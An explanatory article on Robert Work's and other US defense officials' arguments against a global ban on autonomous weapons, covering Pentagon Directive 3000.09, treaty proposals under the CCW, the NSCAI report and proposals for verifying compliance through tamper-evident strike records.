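# Robert Work and US defense officials on why an autonomous weapons ban would fail

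## Which weapons would a ban cover, and what does US policy allow?

Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, and several other American defense officials have opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. A ban would be a binding treaty that prohibits states from developing, deploying or using them. The officials' best-known objection is that rivals such as Russia and China would break the treaty and nobody could prove it. Supporters of a ban hold that a machine should never decide to kill.

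Work entered defense policy after a career in the Marine Corps. As deputy secretary, the second-ranking post in the Pentagon, he led the third offset strategy, which aimed to counter Russian and Chinese military gains largely through AI and autonomy. He later became vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. The commission's final report, published in March 2021, contains the fullest statement of the case against a ban. In his own paper that year for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Work makes a different argument and describes several real weapons that help show where autonomy begins.

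### Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, classifies weapons by whether a person or the machine selects the target. In the latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, attacks only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. A semi-autonomous weapon can still find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to impact. If the machine selects the target, the weapon is autonomous, even when a person is watching and can call off the attack.

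The CBU-105, one of the examples in Work's CNAS paper, is an air-dropped bomb that scatters 40 submunitions over a group of vehicles. Each submunition uses its own sensors to select a vehicle, but the weapon counts as semi-autonomous because a human chose the group. The CAPTOR, a Cold War naval mine, held a torpedo and released it when its sensors detected a submarine. The crew that laid the mine chose the stretch of sea but could not know which submarine would come by.

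Patriot, the Army's ground-based air and missile defense system, and Aegis, its counterpart on Navy ships, both have an automatic mode that picks out incoming threats and fires at them while operators supervise. LOCAAS was a more autonomous design, a small winged missile meant to fly over an area and hunt for vehicles by itself. The US military tested it but never fielded it because officials judged the risk of hitting the wrong target too high.

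Some of these weapons are decades old, which makes it harder to describe a ban as a way to stop a future technology. A treaty that used the Pentagon's definition and made no exceptions would cover the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis, along with any new drone that hunts for its own targets.

Other definitions would put the boundary elsewhere. Some participants in the UN talks reserve the term for machines with human-level cognition, which no missile now in service has. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the term has no settled meaning, and people routinely conflate "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous". Another common scheme classifies weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of "the loop". Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, objects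 that a human is always in the loop, since people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to release it. That is fair, but it is equally true of a landmine, so it does little to settle which weapons a treaty should forbid.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive governs the design, purchase, testing and use of weapons with autonomous functions throughout the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. It does not cover cyber tools, unarmed vehicles or mines. It therefore would not cover the CAPTOR mine, even though no person selects the submarine that the mine attacks.

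The central rule of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the rule does not require manual control of the weapon or a human in the loop. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

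The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, published at West Point, reads the directive more strictly, arguing that commanders and operators must in practice remain able to understand, intervene in and override the system. Parts of the directive support this reading. It incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. But the directive defines "operator-supervised" weapons, which let an operator stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, as only one kind of autonomous weapon, so the Congressional Research Service's reading fits the definitions better.

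Much of the rest of the policy concerns testing. Developers must show that a weapon works as expected under realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get further instructions from an operator. Later software changes require more testing. The standard allows some error, since the Department of Defense defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission.

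Some weapons also need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and all three officials must approve. They require evidence from tests, including proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it doesn't work as intended. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change substantially.

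The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this review, though not from ordinary testing and legal checks:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against objects
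- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

Of Work's examples, the list exempts the CBU-105 as semi-autonomous, and Patriot and Aegis in their usual role of shooting down incoming missiles. LOCAAS would need the review. The extra scrutiny thus falls mainly on weapons that search for targets to attack.

In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. This is not very surprising given how broad the exemptions are, and it does not show that the United States had no autonomous weapons. The directive does not require the Pentagon to announce reviews, so later ones could easily go unreported.

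The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to report waivers to the congressional defense committees, with the reasons and the expected duration.

Deveraux finds a different gap in the directive, which explains at length how a weapon gets approved but gives commanders little guidance on when and how to use it. Two officers using the same approved weapon in the same town could disagree about what "appropriate" judgment requires.

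### How the policy has changed since 2012

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in November 2012. An administrative change in 2017 updated titles and references. The January 2023 revision kept the human-judgment standard almost word for word. It added the AI ethical principles, a flowchart for deciding which weapons need senior review, and a working group to support the reviewers. It also added geographic limits to the 2012 requirement that a weapon finish its attack within the intended time.

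The 2023 version loosened some safeguards. Under the 2012 version, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost its radio link, it was not allowed to start choosing targets that no authorized person had selected. The 2023 version omits this rule, but a weapon that its makers intend to choose its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, so it doesn't qualify for the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. The 2023 version also adds an exemption for weapons that protect drones and uncrewed vessels.

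In 2012, the waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 wording drops that exception, although a separate passage still requires the military services to carry out legal reviews. The Department of Defense also changed its wording on testing. In 2012 it wrote that testing would "ensure" that weapons work as they should, and in 2023 it wrote that testing would provide "sufficient confidence" that they do.

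The Pentagon called the revision a clarification. In a news story that ASDNews reprinted as *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), it attributed the revision to changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment, and described the directive's core as unchanged. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the rewrite, had told Breaking Defense (2023) some months earlier that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound. Outside specialists whom Breaking Defense consulted also found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, and welcomed a review process that program managers could now follow.

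Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, called the revised policy an inadequate response to the dangers. That criticism is compatible with the Pentagon's account of how little had changed, because anyone who thought the 2012 policy too permissive would object to a revision that kept most of it.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a Pentagon memo on AI, issued that January, had "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement. Later sources do not support this. That summer, Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) described the requirement as established policy, though it noted that the January memo implied a reassessment of earlier restraints. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona also treated the 2023 directive as the governing text when he wrote to the defense secretary in June.

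Gallego was writing because the directive was about to be revised. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. It also directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an adversary might provoke such an incident to turn host countries against American bases. The update was due by September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since, so the 2023 text is the latest one available to the public.

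In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would write the review process into law. According to Liang, the bill would also make "human judgment" more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon record how it selected targets. The House version left more to the Pentagon, and it was unclear whether the Senate language would become law.

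### Three proposals for a treaty

Directive 3000.09 is national policy that binds only the US military, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking another government. It does not ban any autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. The directive also contains no argument about a treaty, so an official who supports it could either favor or oppose a ban.

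People often use "ban" as shorthand for three proposals. The broadest is a total ban, which would outlaw autonomous weapons as a class. Roughly 30 countries have called for one before the weapons spread, according to a Congressional Research Service count in Army Recognition's *U.S. Congress Signals Where the Next U.S. Wars Will Be Won*. What a total ban would cover depends on how it defines autonomous weapons. Under the Pentagon's definition, negotiators would have to exempt missile defenses or ask states to switch off those systems' automatic modes.

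A second group of states and campaigners wants a treaty that requires meaningful human control over the use of force. The phrase resembles the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" but usually implies more, particularly some human control over the weapon after its release, though how much more is disputed. Such a treaty would probably allow a supervised Patriot battery but ban a missile like LOCAAS, which chooses among vehicles while out of contact. A strict version that required a person to approve every target could also ban the CBU-105, which the Pentagon does not class as autonomous.

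In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects their users cannot adequately predict. Its plan would allow other autonomous weapons but restrict the kinds of target, how long and over what area the weapons operate, and their use near civilians. It would also require that a human be able to supervise and intervene. Missile defenses could stay in service under these rules. An objection to a total ban may therefore have little force against the Red Cross plan, and vice versa, because restrictions on how soldiers use a weapon raise different enforcement problems than a ban on owning it.

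Governments have discussed these ideas since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular arms, such as blinding lasers. The CCW works by consensus, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) notes, so any one government can block a new protocol or even the start of negotiations on one. States that want a treaty despite such objections have to negotiate it elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 ban on antipersonnel landmines. A CCW group of governmental experts has held the detailed talks since 2017, most recently under a mandate that ran up to the treaty's conference in November 2026.

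## What did Robert Work and later Pentagon officials argue?

Robert Work began speaking publicly about autonomous weapons as part of the third offset strategy, a plan to deter Russia and China, several years before he attacked the campaign for a ban. He believed both countries had nearly caught up with the United States in guided missiles and in the networks of sensors and command posts that direct them, and the strategy aimed to restore the American lead. Its name refers to two earlier efforts to offset the Soviet bloc's larger forces, first with battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s and then with precision-guided weapons from the 1970s. Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021), in *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a RAND Corporation study, call Work the strategy's primary advocate. They write that when he started, the idea of China as a strategic competitor was still "somewhat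 heretical" in Washington.

### Five technologies and a limit on their use

Work set out the plan in a November 2015 conversation, transcribed in the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*, and more fully a month later in a speech at CNAS. Both times he named five technologies:

- learning machines, which find patterns in intelligence and respond to attacks too fast for people to handle
- human-machine collaboration, in which computers help people decide, as the F-35's helmet display does for its pilot
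- assisted human operations, such as wearable electronics and possibly exoskeletons for infantry
- human-machine combat teaming, in which crewed and uncrewed vehicles fight together
- autonomous weapons that share data over a network and keep working under jamming and cyberattack

In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, Work (2015) used the last term inconsistently, calling these weapons "semi-autonomous" when he described them and "autonomous" when he listed all five again shortly afterwards. His main example was a salvo of seven missiles fired at enemy ships. One missile flies high and sends back information on how the ships defend themselves, and a commander then changes the software of the next seven missiles. Work expected the 2017 budget to include $12 billion to $15 billion for war games, experiments and demonstrations of such ideas.

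Work justified the spending by pointing to what rivals were doing. China was investing heavily in robotics, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, had predicted robotic units that could conduct operations independently. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, had told Work that the United States was already in this competition, whether or not it wanted to be.

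Work also repeatedly promised to limit machines' authority to use lethal force. In the CNAS speech he said that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, except in defense against attacks at machine speed. His example of the exception was Israel's Iron Dome, which calculates where each incoming rocket will land and does not fire at those headed for empty ground. In March 2016, according to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*, he said, "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a ..." In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, delivered in Brussels the next month, he said that AI would empower humans and would not make independent decisions on lethal force.

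This still allows for autonomous weapons, as Work explained in December 2016 at an event at Brookings, a Washington think tank (*Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition*, transcript, 2016). He recalled an American air group commander in the Second World War who told his pilots to attack a carrier if they found one, otherwise a battleship, otherwise a heavy cruiser, and so on down the list. Work would give an autonomous weapon the same kind of list. He said a human would still be in control because a human had chosen and ranked the targets.

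But that weapon is autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, because "any carrier, or failing that any battleship" is only a class of target. Work's promise that a human would make every offensive decision to kill therefore did not rule out weapons that a ban would prohibit.

In *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), Work asked himself whether the United States would ever build a completely autonomous robot that used lethal force, and answered no. He added that officials would need to look at the question again in 30 years.

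### Rivals who might delegate more

The argument most often attributed to Work concerns authoritarian governments. He gave its fullest early version in the December 2015 speech, where he offered "a hypothesis" that regimes which see their own people as the weak link will "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". As evidence, he cited the Soviet Union's plan for a fully automatic network to find and strike targets. American networks, by contrast, relied on people throughout, including in chat rooms where pilots told each other what they had just seen.

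Work repeated the point through 2016 and into 2017, usually qualifying it with "may" or "might". At the March 2016 event, he added that autonomous weapons could appeal to such regimes because they concentrate the power to act in a few leaders' hands. Two months later, he asked what the United States should do if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines turn out to decide faster than people, even if they decide badly. He left open the question, which Scharre (2018) quotes in *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*.

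One Cold War program is weak evidence of how Russia or China will behave now, and Work overstated the contrast with American practice. In the 2017 interview he described Soviet commanders pressing the "I believe button" and letting the machine decide. At Brookings a few weeks earlier, he had used the same phrase for American sailors who switch Aegis to automatic when 60 missiles are coming at them. He was distinguishing attack from defense, which is a real difference, but a ban based on the Pentagon's definition would not make that distinction.

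Work did not mention a treaty in the Reagan forum conversation, the CNAS speech or the 2017 interview, and he did not raise one at Brookings when the moderator asked him about machines deciding when to shoot. His worry about rivals was not a claim that they would break a ban, because a country that has signed nothing can hand decisions to machines without violating an agreement. The worry could even support a treaty, since a government that fears its rivals' weapons has a reason to want limits on them. It becomes an argument against a ban only with the further claim that rivals would sign and then secretly defect, or that they would stay out while others disarmed. Work made neither claim on these occasions.

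### The 2019 attack on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

In August 2019, two years after leaving office, Work criticized the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at an AI conference at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The campaign, which supported a ban, was then a coalition of 113 non-governmental organizations in 57 countries. According to Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots ‘Unethical’ & ‘Immoral’*, Work objected that it was trying to outlaw a weapon that chooses its own targets with no human direction or supervision. "The weapon doesn't exist!" he said, adding that it might never be feasible and that there was no evidence a Western army would use it. He also argued that the proposed ban was so broad that it would stop AI from helping analysts, artillery crews and pilots find targets more accurately. He said the campaigners were therefore willing to sacrifice American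 troops and civilians to prevent something that might never happen, which he called unethical and immoral.

Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, replied that Work had misunderstood the proposal. The campaign wanted a treaty requiring meaningful human control over the use of force, which would in effect prohibit fully autonomous weapons. She agreed that those weapons did not exist yet and said this was the reason for a preemptive ban. She argued that national policy was not enough because only international law could deal with the moral, legal and security problems.

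Wareham's argument about scope was stronger, at least as she described the treaty. Software that helps an analyst or a pilot find a target leaves the decision to attack with a person, so a requirement for human control would not obviously affect it. Whether the weapon existed depends on the definition. Gen. Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had said in August 2016 that a completely robotic system able to decide whether to harm an adversary "is here", though not very good, a remark Scharre also quotes. Work's examples of autonomous weapons include the CAPTOR mine, which the Navy fielded in 1979. His 2019 claim holds only for a machine free of all human direction, and a ban limited to such machines would restrict the US military very little.

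Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who supports a ban, suggested to Breaking Defense that Work propose treaty language that would allow the uses Work thought beneficial while preventing weapons of mass destruction. Russell mainly feared large swarms of cheap drones, which terrorists or brutal regimes could use for mass killing. Work was more worried about AI in command centers, such as a system that could launch nuclear weapons on its own or tell Chinese commanders that an American attack was coming and they should strike first. He wanted the United States to work with Russia and China to keep such systems from being built. In the remarks Breaking Defense reported, he did not argue that those countries would cheat on a ban.

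### The "moral imperative" and the AI commission

In January 2021, during two days of public meetings of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), Work argued that autonomous weapons should make fewer mistakes than people do in battle, and so reduce casualties and skirmishes caused by misidentified targets (Dastin and Dave, 2021, *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*). "It is a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis," he said.

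Work's remark is narrower than the headline suggests. He was defending research into whether autonomous weapons would be more accurate, which he still called a hypothesis. That is an argument against banning their development, but not against banning their use until someone has shown that they work. His argument also doesn't depend on what Russia or China would do. In her reply, Wareham addressed the commission as a whole, saying its emphasis on competing with those two countries would encourage arms races.

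The commission's job was to advise policymakers on AI. According to The Washington Times (2021), members of Congress, the secretary of defense and the secretary of commerce chose its members. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission. Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021) reported that the members approved the final report unanimously and submitted it on March 1, 2021.

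The case against a ban is in the report's fourth chapter, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. The commissioners first argue that properly tested autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war, that the Pentagon's procedures are good enough to ensure this, and that there is little evidence of similar procedures in Russia or China. They then give their reasons for opposing a global treaty:

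- States have not agreed on a definition, and one clear enough to be useful might restrict weapons that the United States already has.
- Nobody could verify compliance, because inspectors would need access to the software inside other countries' weapons.
- Promises from Russia or China would probably be empty.
- The pressure of a treaty would fall mainly on countries that obey international law, including the United States and its allies.
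- A treaty could divide the allies, and if some joined without the United States, their forces would find it harder to fight alongside American ones.

The commission's report contains the familiar argument about cheating and verification in full. It is fair to say that Work endorsed it, since he was vice chair and the vote was unanimous, but the report is a collective text and doesn't show which passages he wrote or pressed for. He was also no longer a serving official, having left the Pentagon in July 2017. The commission could only make recommendations, though it said it supported the government's existing opposition to a treaty.

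The NSCAI commissioners wrote that a ban was "not currently" in the interest of the United States or of international security. They left open later agreements on particular technologies if someone found a way to verify them, and asked the government to fund research on verification. They also wanted Russia and China to pledge that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons, even though nobody could verify that pledge.

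### Work's own paper of April 2021

Eight weeks after the commission reported, Work published *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (CNAS, 2021) under his own name. Although he had been the commission's vice chair, he does not argue in the paper, as the commission did, that adversaries would cheat on a treaty or that a treaty could not be verified. When he writes of verification, he means testing that American weapons work as designed.

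Work begins with the first mass-produced American weapon with autonomous functions, the Mk-24 "Fido", a torpedo that listened for German submarines and steered itself toward them from May 1943. Homing missiles, laser-guided bombs and automatic air defenses followed. Work concludes that such weapons have been effective, reliable and safe for eight decades. However, most of his examples are semi-autonomous, and the fully autonomous ones have seen much less combat. The Navy withdrew its Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which could search an area for ships, without ever using it in combat, and the Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS.

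The paper's main positive claim is that autonomy makes weapons more discriminating. Half the bombs American aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from the target, while guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less on average. Work expects AI to improve target identification in a similar way. Misidentification caused about half the civilian casualties US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, according to an analysis he cites, and people made most of those errors. In 1988, the overloaded commanders of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Work suggests that better software for combining the ship's data might have prevented this.

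These figures support the use of guidance and decision aids more than machines that choose targets. A bomb can steer precisely to a point that a person picked, and the software Work imagines on the *Vincennes* would have informed the crew's decision. But in a CNAS publication, Work says that weapons that select targets entirely on their own carry a higher risk of hitting friendly forces or noncombatants than semi-autonomous weapons do. He says the US military has therefore limited them to certain classes of target and restricted the area and duration of their search.

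Work then proposes seven principles for using these weapons in combat. In brief:

1. A responsible human chain of command must direct and oversee every use.
2. Only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill someone, including by activating a weapon that will select its own targets.
3. People cannot transfer responsibility for the use of force to a machine.
4. Anyone who authorizes an attack must know enough about the weapon, the target and the surroundings to judge whether it is lawful.
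5. Once a person has started the attack, the weapon may finish it without further oversight, within set limits.
6. A deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack meets the standard of human judgment, so supervision of the later steps is optional.
7. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is misbehaving and investigate any unintended attack on noncombatants.

The second and sixth principles put into writing what Work had meant at Brookings. He insists that a human decide whether to launch the weapon, but after that the machine may choose targets.

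Work uses the CBU-105 to show why he rejects supervision of every step. The bomb's 40 submunitions attack within seconds of release. If a person had to approve or stop each one, the military would need 40 operators for a single bomb. Work warns that such a rule could push commanders back to unguided weapons, which kill more bystanders.

That is a good objection to a treaty that requires human control over each step. It does not apply to a treaty that only requires a human to select the target group, because the crew that drops a CBU-105 already does this.

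The commission used almost the same words as Work about supervision, calling a blanket requirement "neither realistic nor desirable" and giving the same warning about unguided weapons. The overlap does not extend to the passages about a treaty. Work offers his principles as a basis for international norms. He thanks Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive, for comments on the draft.

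### From Work's later remarks to Replicator

By September 2022, Work sounded less certain about authoritarian governments. "We don't know how authoritarian countries will view this," he told reporters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits*. He thought they might give machines more authority than the West would, and that the subject was worth discussing with them. He favored arms control talks on the systems he considered most dangerous, those that could order a preemptive or retaliatory strike by themselves. He was listed by then as chairman of the board of SparkCognition Government Systems, an AI contractor, which gave him a commercial interest in military AI.

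Some serving officers went further than Work. In February 2022, Gen. David Thompson, the second-ranking officer of the Space Force, told Air Force Academy cadets that the United States would need machines that decide to kill. He said work on the ethical problems "can't wait".

The Pentagon's best-known autonomy program of the following years was Replicator. Kathleen Hicks, who held Work's old post of deputy secretary, announced it on August 28, 2023. She promised to field several thousand autonomous systems on land, at sea and in the air within 18 to 24 months, all cheap enough for commanders to risk losing. Replicator was meant to counter China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. Work had often said that the United States would not try to match a rival tank for tank, but Hicks did want large numbers of drones and uncrewed boats.

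The Pentagon missed its target, reportedly delivering hundreds of systems instead of thousands by the August 2025 deadline. That year it moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. A separate program, Drone Dominance, had a budget of about $1 billion to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by 2027. Neither number is a count of autonomous weapons as the Pentagon defines them, because an operator may still choose the target for a drone that flies itself, and pilots steer many small attack drones by remote control.

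Hicks presented Replicator as a response to the number of ships and missiles China had, not to the failure of a ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not have reduced that number, so her reason would have applied even if the UN talks had succeeded.

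## Could anyone check that a ban was being obeyed?

The AI commission began its case against a treaty by objecting that states had not agreed on what to ban and that nobody could check whether a state had complied. The commissioners thought the inability to check compliance would defeat a treaty even if diplomats agreed on what to ban.

### Agreeing on a definition

When the NSCAI reported in March 2021, governments had been discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW for seven years without agreeing on a definition. Its commissioners doubted that any definition could make clear what states had to give up without "overly constraining existing U.S. military capabilities". For example, a definition based on what a weapon can do would include the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis. One based on a weapon's purpose could exclude them as defensive, but then any government could call its new weapon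 defensive too.

The commissioners overstated the problem. They rejected a prohibition on "AI-enabled and autonomous weapon systems", but a person chooses the target for many AI-enabled weapons. Campaigners were asking for rules on autonomous weapons, a much smaller class.

States have since agreed on a definition, which the CCW's group of governmental experts adopted by consensus among 128 countries in September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the version under discussion in August 2026 "workable and principled" in its *Working Paper Submitted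 to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

On the last day of the talks, the group's Dutch chair said the definition depends on what a weapon can do, according to a United Nations transcript. He said the group had considered wording about a weapon's purpose but had not adopted it. The definition includes a weapon that finds its own targets within a category. The chair distinguished this from an attack on a specific group, such as a formation the attackers have identified themselves. This is close to the Pentagon's distinction. A weapon given Work's ranked list of carriers, battleships and cruisers would be autonomous, but a CBU-105 dropped on a chosen column of vehicles probably would not.

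The commission was partly right, because a definition based on capability does cover Patriot and Aegis. But a weapon that fits the definition is not automatically banned. The GGE on LAWS draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons only in certain cases, for example when their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require. It also mentions the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", so negotiators could define the class broadly and then exempt missile defenses.

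The agreed definition is not part of a treaty. Türkiye accepted it as a description that states could still change, and said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the CCW's review conference in November 2026 decided only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal status, after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Even so, the commission's statement that states have no agreed definition is out of date. The only part of the objection that remains is a dispute over which weapons to exempt.

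### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Inspectors can check a missile treaty by counting missiles. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, they made hundreds of site visits in the first few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Satellites also helped. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that these methods all rely on physical measurements, which trained experts can confirm against an objective standard. AI has no equivalent yet. Researchers can study the inner workings of a neural network, but their methods do not produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

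Autonomy in a drone is largely a matter of software. The same aircraft, with the same camera, computer and radio, can attack targets its pilot selects or select its own. Even supporters of a ban accept that this is a serious problem. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wrote that making a semi-autonomous weapon fully autonomous "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". They belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other specialists who want limits on military robots. They judged it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option.

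Inspecting the hardware helps only a little. Gubrud (2014) noted in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that inspectors can reasonably infer that a weapon is meant to work alone if it has neither a cockpit nor a link to a remote operator. They learn almost nothing from finding a link, because the weapon may also be able to fight without it.

Inspectors would therefore have to examine the code. The NSCAI commissioners said inspectors would need access at short notice, and that states would refuse because it would create "unacceptable risks to the security of their systems". An enemy who knew how a missile recognizes ships, for example, could more easily disguise its own. Even with access, inspectors might not be able to tell whether a state was complying. Gubrud observed that even clear, well-documented software is hard to interpret, and a state with something to hide could deliberately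 obscure its code. It could also change the software the day after the inspectors left.

The 2026 talks support the commission's prediction that states would refuse. Türkiye, which exports armed drones, put on record that nothing in the experts' report should be read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data. The following week, Russia said that states should decide for themselves which forms of human control to use, according to the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That would leave inspectors without a common standard. Under the December 2025 draft, each state would review and test its own weapons and investigate its own incidents, with no provision for inspectors.

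Outsiders also can't reliably tell from a strike whether a person or the weapon chose the target. Suppose a drone hits a truck after jamming has cut the drone's radio link. The operator may have selected the truck a minute earlier and left the drone to follow it, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Or the drone may have found the truck by itself. The video and wreckage could be identical in both cases.

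### Checking the order instead of the weapon

Gubrud and Altmann propose that a state challenged about a particular strike should have to prove that a person selected the target and ordered the attack, rather than that its weapons lack an autonomous mode. Their treaty would still ban autonomous weapons, except for supervised systems that shoot down incoming missiles and shells too fast for people to handle.

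Eight years later, the NSCAI commissioners proposed a similar idea. They asked the Departments of Defense and Energy to lead research on verifying future limits without revealing sensitive details. They suggested that weapons could produce "authenticatable records of operation", which foreign inspectors would spot-check in a challenge inspection, a visit prompted by suspicion of a violation. The same chapter lists "detailed auditing" of operators' and commanders' decisions among the benefits of well-designed autonomous weapons. Records good enough for an American investigation would provide much of what a treaty inspector would need.

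Gubrud and Altmann describe how such records could work. Imagine that a country has registered its armed drones with a treaty organization, and that one of them destroys a truck:

1. The operator's console records the video the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the order to fire, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The country keeps this record.
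2. A computer runs the record through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of, say, 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the record would produce a different string, and nobody can reconstruct the video from the string.
3. A "glass box", a tamper-resistant device whose design is public, stores the hash and the time of the order, 14:02:07. It sends both to a second box on the drone, which separately logs a shot at 14:02:09.
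4. Inspectors visit from time to time to check the boxes and collect the hashes and times. They do not see the records.
5. A neighboring country claims that the drone chose the truck by itself. The treaty organization asks for the record of that strike, computes its hash and compares the result with the hash it already holds.

If the two hashes match, the country has not altered the record since the box stored its hash. The times show that the order came before the shot, and the copy on the drone shows that the drone was in contact with that console. If the hashes differ, or the drone fired with no order on file, the country has to explain why, although a faulty box could produce the same result. In either case, the inspectors see the record of one strike and none of the targeting code.

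The scheme would leak a little information. Anyone who broke into the treaty organization's database would see when and how often a country's drones had fired, which an army at war would rather keep secret. The scheme's designers write that an intruder would find only "strings of gibberish", which is true of the hashes but not of the times stored beside them.

Record-keeping has some diplomatic support. The July 2026 draft of the UN experts' report included a requirement that the operation of autonomous weapons be traceable and explainable, and the ICRC urged governments to keep that requirement. A state could meet it without showing its records to anyone else.

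### What the records would miss

A matching hash shows that nobody changed the record later, but the record could have been false from the start. Software could issue the order while a camera filmed a person sitting at the controls. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. AI agents that log their own actions raise the same problem. *Hearsay* (2026) treats such a log as tamper-evident only if an outsider can check it against something the logging software did not write. The glass boxes would provide that check as long as the state could not feed them false data.

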